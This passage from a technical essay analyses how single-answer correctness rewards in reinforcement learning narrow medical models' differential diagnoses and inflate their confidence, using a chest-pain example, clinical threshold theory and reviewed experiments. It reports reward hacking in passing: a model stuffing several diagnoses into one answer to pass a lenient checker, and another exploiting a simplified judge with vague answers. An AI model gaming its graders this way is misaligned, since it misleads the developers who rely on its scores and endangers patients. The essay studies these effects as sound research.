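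The result would change if A and B were equally likely, because every mixture of the two would then earn the same expected reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) distinguishes a single best answer, which takes all the probability, from several equally good answers, which leave infinitely many policies tied for best.

### Does the choice of algorithm protect the rarer diagnosis?

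GRPO gives a correct answer a larger advantage the rarer it is in its group, which might seem to protect C. Let t be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several common algorithms, given binary rewards, maximise the average over all questions of some increasing function of t. The functions below for GRPO and rejection sampling are idealised versions that assume many samples per question. Rejection sampling trains the model on its own correct answers and discards the rest. The last column applies each function to the chest-pain patient.

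| Algorithm | Function of t that it maximises | Best policy at 55/30/15 |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | t | Always A |
| GRPO | arcsin √t | Always A |
| Rejection sampling | log t | 55% A, 30% B, 15% C |

GRPO's function favours C somewhat more than REINFORCE's does, but whenever one diagnosis has more than half the probability, always naming it is still the best policy. With three equally likely diagnoses, however, spreading the answers evenly scores 0.62, while always giving the same one scores 0.52. GRPO may therefore preserve a differential when no diagnosis is clearly the most likely.

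Rejection sampling preserves all three diagnoses because the logarithm falls without limit as t approaches zero. A policy that never gives C therefore does disastrously on the 15 patients in a hundred who have it, and the best policy gives each diagnosis as often as it occurs. Davis and Recht say that the choice of function doesn't change the optimum for a flexible enough model, since such a model can put all its probability on correct answers to every question. That holds when the text of a question settles its answer, as exam writers intend, but not when patients who look alike have different diseases.

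The binary reward therefore eliminates C when combined with an algorithm that maximises accuracy or something close to it, but not by itself. HuatuoGPT-o1, Med-RLVR and AlphaMed all used such algorithms (PPO or GRPO).

### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

Many developers subtract a penalty that grows as the trained model's answers drift away from those of the model it started as. They usually measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. Training then maximises

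expected reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where the weight β sets the price of drifting. The best policy under this objective has an exact form, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives: each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(V/β), where V is the answer's expected reward.

If the starting model answers in proportion to the true probabilities and the weight is 0.1, A gets 0.55 × e^5.5 = 134.6, B gets 0.30 × e^3 = 6.0, and C gets 0.15 × e^1.5 = 0.67. Dividing each by their sum, 141.3, gives about 95% for A, 4% for B and half a percent for C. Repeating the calculation with other weights shows how quickly the differential narrows.

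| Penalty weight β | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0.415 |
| 1 | 62.2% | 26.4% | 11.4% | 0.438 |
| 0.5 | 68.8% | 22.8% | 8.4% | 0.459 |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 4.3% | 0.5% | 0.537 |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.549 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.550 |

The narrowing is fast because linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) explain in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. A's expected reward is 0.40 higher than C's. Dividing that by the weight of 0.1 gives 4, and e^4 is about 55, so the odds of A against C rise from 3.7 to 1 to 200 to 1. They write that at a weight of 0.001, effectively one answer remains. In their view, the training objective itself specifies this loss of diversity.

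*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer keeps some probability. Both conclusions are mathematically correct, but they use different definitions of collapse. A clinician would consider a diagnosis missing if it appeared only once in 210 answers. The chance that at least one of eight answers is C falls from 73% in the starting model to 4% after training with a weight of 0.1.

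Raising the weight of the KL penalty preserves more of the differential but reduces accuracy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward. It describes the penalty as only opposing that pressure, so developers have to tune it carefully. Some developers omit the penalty, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did in their experiments on confidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

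The process that removes C also corrects mistakes. If the starting model had mistakenly answered B 55% of the time and A only 30%, training with a weight of 0.1 would raise A to 86% of its answers, an improvement developers want. All these figures describe the theoretically optimal policy, and only experiments can show how close a real model comes to it.

### What earns nothing

The model gets the same reward for answering A whether it hedges or sounds certain. The reward also doesn't depend on how harmful a mistake is. Answering A scores 0 whether the patient has B or C, though a patient with C may die of the mistake. An honest "I can't tell yet" also scores 0, the same as a wrong diagnosis.

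*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess on an exam because a blank earns nothing. The paper proves that if a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the question. This is because some answer has a chance of being right, so guessing it earns more than zero on average. For the chest-pain patient, even naming C, the least likely diagnosis, earns 0.15 on average.

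*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is about evaluation more than training. It examines ten popular benchmarks, nine of which used binary grading and gave no credit for abstaining. Developers choose between models partly by such scores. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and more than three quarters of its answers were wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Using the binary score as the training reward favours guessing more directly, because the algorithm adjusts the model towards whatever earns more reward.

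### Careful reasoning can still pay

The argument so far concerns the final answer, but a reasoning model writes a lot before giving one. If comparing several diagnoses helps the model find the right one, responses that compare them will earn more reward, and training will make comparison more frequent even without rewarding it directly. This is a serious objection to the idea that outcome-based rewards train premature closure. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes a similar argument about reasoning in general. Its analysis scores the chain of reasoning and the final answer separately, and only the final answer determines the reward.

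We can use the formula for the penalised optimum to calculate the size of the effect. Suppose a model compares the possible diagnoses in half of its responses and commits to one at once in the other half. It is right 70% of the time when it compares and 60% when it commits at once. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the model at the optimum compares diagnoses in 73% of its responses, up from 50%. In the cirrhosis case from the student experiment, for example, comparing cirrhosis with recurrent cancer should make a correct answer more likely, because the signs in the liver and blood vessels distinguish the two.

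The objection applies only partly to the chest-pain patient. However long a model reasons about those findings, no answer can be right more than 55% of the time. Once the model has worked out that A is the most likely diagnosis, considering C further cannot raise its reward. Comparison can raise the reward only by changing the leading diagnosis, so the model gains nothing by recognising that a less likely and more dangerous one needs a test. A model could also discuss all three in its reasoning and then give only A as its answer. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that the reward shortens reasoning than against the claim that it removes unlikely diagnoses from the answers.

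Careful and hasty responses will often be equally accurate. The reward then favours neither, and in theory the drift penalty determines how often the trained model gives each. Dymetman shows that as the penalty weight shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with its incorrect outputs removed and its correct ones kept in their original proportions. If a quarter of the starting model's correct responses mentioned C, a quarter of the trained model's responses would too.

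He doubts that real training reaches the filtered model. A real network can only approximate that model, and at low penalty weights a small gain in correctness outweighs a large loss of variety. His toy example has five possible outputs, three of them correct. One policy stays close to the filtered model and is correct 93% of the time. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same output in 88% of cases. By his formula, the second policy scores higher when the penalty weight is below about 0.06. If medical training works the same way, the habit of mentioning C could disappear even though it never reduced the model's reward.

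### Why would confidence rise?

The binary reward neither penalises nor favours overconfidence, so if a model's confidence rises during training, the reward alone doesn't explain why.

Some of the overconfidence may come from how researchers measure confidence. If they ask the model repeatedly and count how often it gives A, its confidence on the chest-pain patient in the example above rises from 55% to 95%, while A remains right for only 55% of such patients. This follows directly from the narrowing of the answers. Overconfidence in a percentage that the model writes after its answer needs a different explanation. In the starting model, confident wording may accompany correct answers more often than wrong ones. An algorithm that reinforces every word of a correct response would then reinforce the confidence too. That mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't necessarily follow from the mathematics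 of the reward.

The training algorithm can also cause overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so the models should have become calibrated, but GRPO made them extremely overconfident. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, it drove predictions to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values available. In a second test, a 4-billion-parameter language model trained with GRPO to predict the results of real gene-perturbation experiments had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29. The error was only 0.04 with PPO, a variant of REINFORCE, or GRPO without its division by the group's standard deviation. Accuracy was nearly the same for all of them, so checking accuracy alone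 would have missed the problem.

The division can cause overconfidence because it changes how much different outcomes count. When a model mostly predicts high probabilities, the occasional "no" produces widely scattered scores, and dividing by that large spread shrinks the penalty for having been too sure. Bereket and Leskovec rewarded models for their stated probabilities, so the result doesn't carry over directly to training that doesn't score confidence. It does show that a detail of GRPO can produce overconfidence even under a reward that discourages it.

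### The clinical standard for acting

Naming the most likely diagnosis is the right rule for an exam, but medicine has an older rule for acting under uncertainty that often gives a different answer. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* recounts that the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described a treatment threshold in 1975 for a doctor who must decide whether to treat and has no further test to order. They extended the approach to testing in 1980.

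Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the definitions. The net benefit B is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it. The net harm H is how much worse off a patient without the disease is with treatment than without it. If p is the probability of disease, treating does more good than harm on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (B + H)

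Suppose treating C brings a benefit of 19 units to a patient who has it and a harm of 1 unit to a patient who doesn't. The threshold for treatment is then 1/20, or 5%. C's probability of 15% is well above that, and the expected benefit of treatment (0.15 × 19 = 2.85 units) exceeds the expected harm (0.85 × 1 = 0.85 units). Treating C is therefore worthwhile, even though A is nearly four times as likely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes real decisions with low and high thresholds. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

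In two papers, Kalai and colleagues reach the same formula by considering exam scoring. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, a test-taker should answer only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is Pauker and Kassirer's threshold with a benefit of 1 and a harm of L. Binary grading sets L to zero, so the threshold is zero and a test-taker should answer whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that their framework doesn't distinguish errors of different magnitude. A single value of L would still penalise a missed C as much as a missed B, whereas the clinical rule gives each disease its own threshold.

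The 5% threshold depends on the values given to the benefit and harm of treatment, which depend partly on the patient. Someone who counts the harm of unnecessary treatment twice as heavily has a threshold of 2/21, or about 9.5%, which C still exceeds. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that doctors have seldom used the model, because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice. They also show that the formula counts the same outcome twice when the disease is defined by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to determine the threshold. These problems don't justify the rule of naming the most likely diagnosis, which amounts to assuming that every correct diagnosis is worth the same.

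### When another test is worth having

A test is useful only if its result could change what the doctor does. The blood test could do that for the chest-pain patient, because a positive result raises the probability of C to 76%, above the 5% threshold, and a negative result lowers it to 1.8%, below the threshold. The table compares three ways of managing a hundred such patients, leaving out the costs of the test.

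| Policy | Patients with C who get treatment for it | Patients without C who get that treatment | Net benefit in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss C | 0 of 15 | 0 of 85 | 0 |
| Treat everyone for C | 15 of 15 | 85 of 85 | 200 |
| Test, then treat the positives | 13.5 of 15 | 4.25 of 85 | 252 |

Testing is worth about half a unit per patient more than treating everyone, so it is the best choice as long as its risk, expense and delay add up to less than that. The best choice also depends on the probability of disease. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer split the treatment threshold in two once a test is available. The doctor should rule the disease out without a test if its probability is below the testing threshold, and treat without one if it is above the test-treatment threshold.

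With these numbers, and a test that places no burden on the patient, the thresholds are about 0.3% and 33%. Outside that range neither result changes the decision, because a positive result at 0.3% would raise the probability of C only to 5%, and a negative result at 33% would lower it only to 5%. If the test's burden on the patient is a tenth of a unit, the range shrinks to between 0.9% and 30%.

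By these thresholds, closing on A is premature if another diagnosis is still probable enough that testing for it or treating it would do more good than dismissing it. C meets that condition at 15%. A negative result lowers its probability to 1.8%, which is too low to treat, so the doctor can then close the case unless a second, independent test of the same quality would do the patient less than about a quarter of a unit of harm.

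An outcome-based reward sometimes reflects the value of a test. If a model could order the blood test for the chest-pain patient, then answer C after a positive result and A after a negative one, it would be right 66% of the time instead of 55%, and the binary reward would favour testing. But suppose the probabilities were 60% for A, 38% for B and 2% for C. A positive result would raise C to 27%, far above the treatment threshold, but A would still be the most likely diagnosis at 45%. In 10,000 such patients, the test would detect 180 of the 200 cases of C, but the model's best single answer would be right no more often than without the test.

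By the same arithmetic, never closing a differential also does harm. If C has a probability of 0.1%, testing 100,000 patients finds 90 cases and leads to 4,995 unnecessary treatments, a net loss of 3,285 units compared with dismissing C. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* notes that unnecessary investigation is often expensive and sometimes harmful. Twenty unrelated tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, produce at least one false positive in 64% of patients who have none of the diseases. When the evidence already justifies treatment, further testing delays it. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* says that doctors should stop testing and start treating once a patient has crossed the treatment threshold.

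## Does training on one answer narrow a model's diagnoses?

In theory, a binary correctness reward should make a model give its leading diagnosis more often and the others less. But we can't determine from the mathematics how far this shift goes in a real model before training ends, or whether a model asked for a list would still include a diagnosis it no longer gives as its single answer. Experiments on trained models partly answer both questions.

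### One diagnosis or three

The most direct test on medical cases is the DDXPlus experiment by Puri and colleagues. They trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, on 25,000 synthetic patients, each with a reference list of plausible diagnoses given the symptoms and medical history. They trained two versions to give a single diagnosis and two to give three diagnoses per response, with a Brier penalty for one version of each kind. The three-diagnosis versions earned a point for each diagnosis on the reference list, but nothing if they repeated a diagnosis.

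To compare the versions, the researchers drew three responses from each single-answer model and treated them as a set. They also asked the single-answer models and the untrained model for three diagnoses in one response.

| Training | Request at test time | Coverage | Share of answers that differ | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Three diagnoses | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| One answer | One diagnosis, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
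| One answer | Three diagnoses | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Three answers | Three diagnoses | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| None | Three diagnoses with confidence | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| One answer, Brier penalty | One diagnosis, sampled three times | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| One answer, Brier penalty | Three diagnoses with confidence | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Three answers, Brier penalty | Three diagnoses with confidence | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

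Coverage here counts the correct diagnoses among the model's answers, not how much of the reference list the model found. The paper's formula divides that count by three, which gives a share. But the table's heading describes an average number per set, and the figures for a coding task exceed 1, which is impossible for a share. So 0.79 might mean an average of more than two correct diagnoses out of three, or fewer than one. The methods rank in the same order either way.

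The difference grew with more sampling. In 30 answers to the same case, the single-answer model gave about four different diagnoses on average, and the three-answer model gave about eight. Part of that gap arises because the three-answer model had to give three different diagnoses in every answer, while the single-answer model could repeat the same one. But the three-answer model also gave more correct diagnoses, so the extra ones weren't all filler.

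The three-answer model's top-1 accuracy was lower than the single-answer model's, at 0.42 compared with 0.50. The request for a list, rather than the training, may account for the whole difference, because the single-answer model also dropped to 0.42 when asked for three diagnoses. On trivia questions with some of the evidence removed, both models had a top-1 accuracy of 0.19, and on the coding task the three-answer model did much better (0.49 compared with 0.29).

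In one published case, alternative diagnoses appear in the single-answer model's reasoning but not in its answer. The patient is a 61-year-old man with heart failure and chronic lung disease who is coughing blood and has stabbing chest pain, fever and shortness of breath. The reference list has nine diagnoses, including pneumonia, tuberculosis, a lung tumour and angina. The single-answer model's reasoning covers pneumonia, lung cancer, fungal infection and bronchiectasis, but its answer is tuberculosis, with 95% confidence. The three-answer model gives pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and tuberculosis.

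The experiment shows that two rewards lead to different behaviour, but it doesn't show whether single-answer training reduced the variety the model started with. That would require repeated single answers from before and after training, and Puri and colleagues didn't sample any from the untrained model. We don't know whether that model would have given four different diagnoses in 30 answers, or eight, or fifteen.

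### Variety before and after training

Most of the before-and-after comparisons come from mathematics. They usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), Yue and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with RLVR does better than the model without it on one attempt, but worse when both get many attempts. Puri and colleagues cite a similar result from Wu and Choi (2025), in which first attempts improved but the range of answers narrowed.

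The chest-pain patient shows how both can be true. If the model starts by giving each diagnosis as often as that diagnosis is correct, and training with a KL penalty weight of 0.1 reaches the theoretical optimum, about 95% of its answers become A. Over many such patients, pass@1 rises from 42% to 54%, but pass@8 falls from 94% to 64% because eight answers from the trained model seldom include C and often miss B.

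Later work has found the same crossover, though some of it is very small-scale. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training, reports a test on Qwen3-14B that cost about three dollars. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, which the report calls "decisive". The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 correct out of 30, so the whole drop may be one problem. The trained model was still ahead at 16 attempts, which is more than most users would ever make.

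Training also seems to narrow the ways a model reaches a correct answer. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measured the diversity of correct solutions to mathematics problems in two versions of Qwen2.5, before and after two variants of reinforcement learning. On the first of its three diversity measures, the trained models scored lower in all 24 comparisons. This is indirect evidence about diagnosis, because different arguments for one diagnosis don't help a patient who has another.

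Other researchers have found that RLVR can widen what a model can do. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes a model trained to navigate mazes from images. Before training, it never found a valid route through mazes of five or more steps, even in 512 attempts. After training, it could handle about six steps, and it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns, which it had consistently failed before. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sets of findings by proposing that early training concentrates on answers that already work, which may narrow the model, while prolonged training can bring in new ones.

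Two papers from 2026 suggest that narrowing and widening happen at the same time, on different problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual mathematics problems through training. The model became able to solve some problems that it had earlier failed in all 256 attempts, which is good evidence against the claim that RLVR only sharpens abilities a model already has. But it also stopped being able to solve others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains as training went on.

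*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a rule for which problems a model stops solving after training. RLVR helps when the model's most frequent answer is correct, and harms when the correct answer appears in the samples but isn't the most frequent. The paper describes its validation as limited, but the rule is consistent with the arithmetic in the chest-pain example, where the same training helps patients with A and harms those with C.

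A medical model can usually name the dangerous disease already, so learning to solve new mazes has little bearing on a differential. For patients, it matters more whether training removes answers that the model used to give some of the time. Most of the evidence from mathematics indicates that it removes some of them. The loss is harder to estimate in medicine, where the same findings can have different causes.

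Evidence also suggests that the reward itself makes a difference. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models rewarded for success with models rewarded for the logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer. Both succeeded about as often in the standard setting, but the models rewarded for success gave much worse probabilities, because that reward barely distinguishes a wrong answer given 99% probability from one given 100%. The models trained on the logarithm kept some probability on every plausible answer.

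### What happens when someone asks for a list?

In the experiment by Puri and colleagues, the single-answer model could still give most of the less likely diagnoses when prompted for a list, so training had not erased them. Asked for three diagnoses, it reached a coverage of 0.67, compared with 0.31 for the untrained model. Its coverage was 0.62 when the researchers sampled it three times instead.

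Training on 25,000 cases teaches the model the expected wording, which may explain some of its improvement over the untrained model. The researchers marked a diagnosis as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly. One entry on the list for the man coughing blood is "Possible NSTEMI / STEMI", two types of heart attack, so a model that writes "heart attack" gets no credit. The comparison therefore makes a large loss in the model's knowledge of alternatives unlikely, but it doesn't prove that single-answer training more than doubled that knowledge.

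The result was weaker with the Brier penalty, where coverage was 0.49 after single-answer training and 0.41 without training. The single-answer model gave a better list than the untrained model in five of six comparisons across the medical, trivia and coding tasks, with and without that penalty. The exception was coding with the penalty (0.92 compared with 0.97).

The gain from training on lists is less certain than the main table suggests. The table gives a coverage of 0.79 for three diagnoses, but an appendix gives 0.68 on 5,000 test questions. If 0.68 is correct, the model trained to give three diagnoses did practically no better than the single-answer model did when asked for three.

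Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models*, compared a model's answer lists before and after training. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on AlphaMed's multiple-choice questions and asked it for ranked lists of answers to similar questions without the options. List accuracy is the share of questions for which a second model judged that the official answer appeared somewhere in the list. This share was 39.96% before training and 40.06% after, and the lists stayed at a little over two items, so training on single answers caused no measurable loss.

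AlphaMed's own 7-billion-parameter model did much worse, with a list accuracy of 19.25%, although it had learned from the same questions. Taveekitworachai and colleagues point out that it trained for roughly twice as many steps and without their extra reward for correct formatting. When they doubled the training of their own model, multiple-choice accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points and list accuracy fell to 35.46%. Removing the formatting reward lowered list accuracy less, to 37.91%. Each of these results comes from a single run, so the differences could be due to chance, but they fit the idea that longer training on single answers gradually makes a model worse at listing.

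When the researchers gave AlphaMed still more multiple-choice training, its list accuracy fell to 3.57%, probably because the model had largely stopped following the list format rather than because it considered fewer alternatives. Its lists averaged 0.60 items with empty lists included and 1.45 without them, so about six in ten responses had no usable list.

Training AlphaMed on lists instead raised its list accuracy to 57.29%. Qwen2.5 7B, which never went through the multiple-choice stage, reached a similar 56.61% after the same list training. If AlphaMed had lost the alternative answers, it would probably have scored lower than Qwen.

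Training on open questions taught the model to pack several diagnoses into one answer, the opposite of premature closure. This was reward hacking, since the reward was 1 if the official answer appeared anywhere in the model's answer. A reward for "one correct answer" produces single answers only if the checker rejects answers that include other diagnoses. When a stricter judge marked the model's open answers, accuracy fell from about 43% before training to 25% after.

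List accuracy also fell, to 3.59%, again mostly because few responses contained a usable list. When the researchers trained a version without the instruction to reason first, it reached 49.93%. Because changing the prompt can shift the score this much, a poor score on lists is weak evidence about which diagnoses a model knows.

List accuracy is also a limited test of closure because it depends on one official answer per question. If that answer is A, a list of A, B and C scores the same as a list of A and two absurd diagnoses. Taveekitworachai and colleagues tried to correct for this with 1,149 MedQA questions for which experts had recorded every valid answer. They used these questions to check their best model for ranking. Of the 233 lists they had originally marked correct, 133 contained every valid answer, and 55 of those 133 were for questions with more than one valid answer. Another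 43 lists they had marked wrong contained a valid answer.

### Rewarding the list itself

Taveekitworachai and colleagues also rewarded models directly for lists of diagnoses. Their simplest reward is 1 if the official answer appears anywhere in the list. A second, the reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the correct answer, so a correct diagnosis in third place gets a reward of one third. Both require matching text. In a third version, a language model decides whether two diagnoses mean the same thing.

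None of these rewards penalizes extra items, so the researchers tried a length penalty in further experiments. It multiplies the reward by 1 − λ(L − 1), where L is the number of items and λ is the size of the penalty, and the result can't go below zero. The table applies the rewards to the chest-pain patient.

| List | Correct anywhere | Reciprocal rank | Correct anywhere, λ = 0.3 | Reciprocal rank, λ = 0.1 |
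|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| A, B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.595 | 0.63 |
| A, B, C | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| C, B, A | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Both unpenalised rewards favour including C, which the binary correctness reward never does, and the reciprocal rank also favours putting the diagnoses in order of probability. But neither penalises extra diagnoses. Under the simplest list reward, four of the six models the researchers trained produced lists averaging more than 770 items. Under the reciprocal rank, three of the six averaged more than 700. The models tended to repeat items towards the end of these lists, and the researchers suspect that training had made them less likely to stop.

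The rewards worked fairly well when the lists stayed short. Qwen2.5 7B's list accuracy rose from about 40% to 57% with the simplest reward, 62% with the reciprocal rank and 61% with the language-model judge. Its lists averaged about six, seventeen and four items respectively, so some of the gain came from making more guesses. Training with the judge also placed correct answers nearest the top, but the judge was easy to exploit. When the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, the model learned to give vague or grouped answers that the judge accepted, and the model's ranking score under the normal evaluation fell from 49% to 26%.

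List training made Qwen2.5 7B much less accurate on other formats. Its multiple-choice accuracy was 18% to 22%, compared with 39% after multiple-choice training. Qwen3 4B, a newer and smaller model, scored 44% after list training and 45% after multiple-choice training, so the gap seems to depend more on the model than on the list reward.

The length penalty shortened the lists but brought back something like the original problem. In the table, both penalties make A and B the best list, dropping C. In the experiments, a penalty of 0.3 on the simplest reward cut the average list to between 1.2 and 1.4 items in all four models, and list accuracy fell by roughly half. Even a penalty of 0.1 on the reciprocal rank left Qwen2.5 7B with an average of 1.5 items per list and a list accuracy of 36%, below its starting level.

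In the first version of their paper, Taveekitworachai and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning carries over to other answer formats better than imitation does. In the January 2026 revision, which has the current title, they concluded that imitation gives more stable behaviour and that reinforcement learning is often more brittle, depending heavily on the reward. The later conclusion fits the swings described here better.

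### Confidence before and after training

Single-answer training could make a model overconfident in its first diagnosis even if it leaves the alternatives intact. On DDXPlus, Puri and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 0.34 for the single-answer model's diagnoses and 0.16 for the three-answer model's first diagnosis. With the Brier penalty, these errors fell to 0.02 and 0.01.

If both models were overconfident at every level of confidence, their average confidence equals their accuracy plus their ECE. That gives about 84% for the single-answer model, which was right half the time, and about 58% for the three-answer model, which was right 42% of the time. Neither reward depended on confidence, so having to give alternatives seems to have lowered the model's confidence in its first choice. The three-answer model's ECE was also lower on the trivia questions (0.38 compared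 with 0.48), but the two barely differed on the coding task (0.54 and 0.56).

The study gives no ECE for the untrained model, so it can't show that training caused the overconfidence. Damani and colleagues measured confidence before and after training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the training questions and both from another third. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets, which included trivia, science and mathematics. They repeated the experiment with two more models. The last column estimates the average stated confidence by adding accuracy and ECE, as above.

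| Model and test | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Estimated confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 39.7%, 63.0% | 0.53, 0.37 | 93%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other tasks | 53.3%, 53.9% | 0.40, 0.46 | 93%, 100% |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 16.4%, 61.7% | 0.79, 0.38 | 95%, 100% |
| OLMo-2-7B, other tasks | 47.8%, 50.8% | 0.48, 0.48 | 96%, 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 61.1%, 62.7% | 0.34, 0.36 | 95%, 99% |
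| Qwen3-8B, other tasks | 62.8%, 65.5% | 0.28, 0.29 | 91%, 95% |

In the first two rows, calibration improved on the training task and worsened elsewhere, and the last column suggests a single explanation. Confidence rose to nearly 100% in both settings, but accuracy rose only on HotpotQA, where it closed part of the gap between the two. Someone who tested the model only on its training task would conclude that training had made it better calibrated. A medical developer who checks calibration on exam questions like those in the training set could make the same mistake, and the problem would appear only with patients whose cases don't resemble the exam questions.

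The trained Qwen2.5 model's confidence also did not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The probability that a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one was 0.54 before training and 0.50 after, which is chance level. Even on 500 new questions with much of the evidence removed, as in the training set, the trained model was right 46% of the time and had an ECE of 0.54, which again implies a confidence of about 100%.

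One of these questions asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, but both relevant paragraphs are missing from the text provided. The untrained model wrote that the text didn't give his nationality, then guessed Italian from his films, with 80% confidence. The trained model wrote that he "was an American actor" and answered American. Sernas was a French actor born in Lithuania, so both answers were wrong, but only the untrained model pointed out the missing evidence. Damani and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, so it can't show how common the behaviour is.

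Their experiment has a weakness that affects all the confidence estimates. They asked the untrained model to analyse its confidence as part of its response. With the trained model, they added a sentence after its answer, stating that its thinking time was over and leaving the model to fill in a number for its confidence. A model that has just committed to an answer may well give a higher number. When the researchers instead had the trained Qwen2.5 model write an analysis of its uncertainty first, its ECE on the other tasks was 0.39, almost the same as the untrained model's 0.40. The apparent harm from training is therefore no larger than the effect of changing the prompt.

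The other two models also showed little harm on tasks outside the training set, where OLMo-2's ECE didn't change and Qwen3-8B's rose by 0.01. But a second training run of Qwen2.5 on mathematics repeated the original pattern, with ECE falling from 0.39 to 0.26 on mathematics and rising from 0.45 to 0.49 on other tasks. The evidence best supports the view that single-answer training fails to correct existing overconfidence and, in some models, adds a little.

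Bereket and Leskovec found that the division by the standard deviation in GRPO causes overconfidence in models trained to state probabilities. Damani and colleagues and Puri and colleagues both left that step out, so it didn't cause the overconfidence in their models.

Like the unspoken diagnoses, some of the model's doubt may remain after training. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to read the trained model's responses and predict which were correct. It ranked a correct HotpotQA answer above a wrong one 66% of the time, with an expected calibration error of 0.07. But this second model was as large as the first and could have relied on its own knowledge. A much simpler predictor, which used only the trained model's internal activity, ranked the correct answer higher 55% of the time on HotpotQA and 65% on mathematics. The trained model probably retained some information about when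 it was likely to be wrong, at least in mathematics, but its stated confidence didn't reflect it.

Adding a Brier penalty during training had a much larger effect than any prompt. It reduced Qwen2.5's ECE to 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the other tasks. Accuracy was within a percentage point of single-answer training on HotpotQA and slightly higher on the other tasks. Giving half a point for "I don't know" helped less, with an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA and 0.35 on the other tasks. When the researchers rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy was zero.

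## Do current models commit too early on clinical tests?

The training experiments used small research models, while the chatbots that doctors and patients consult are mostly much larger and have gone through several kinds of training. Tests of these larger models have had mixed results. The models usually answer questions that are too vague to answer safely, and in a study that made them request test results, they stopped before seeing most of the results available in the last round. But they often do as well as doctors or better when asked for a list of diagnoses, and they tend to order too much when asked for a care plan. The newest models tested for early commitment date from early 2026, and developers have released others since, so the exact rates may be out of date.

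### When no option is right

Handler and colleagues tested five models between November 2025 and April 2026: GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026, and DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in early 2025. They took 500 questions from MedQA and 490 from AfriMed-QA, a collection from medical schools across Africa, and deleted the correct option from half of each set. They then mixed the altered and intact questions and didn't tell the models which were which.

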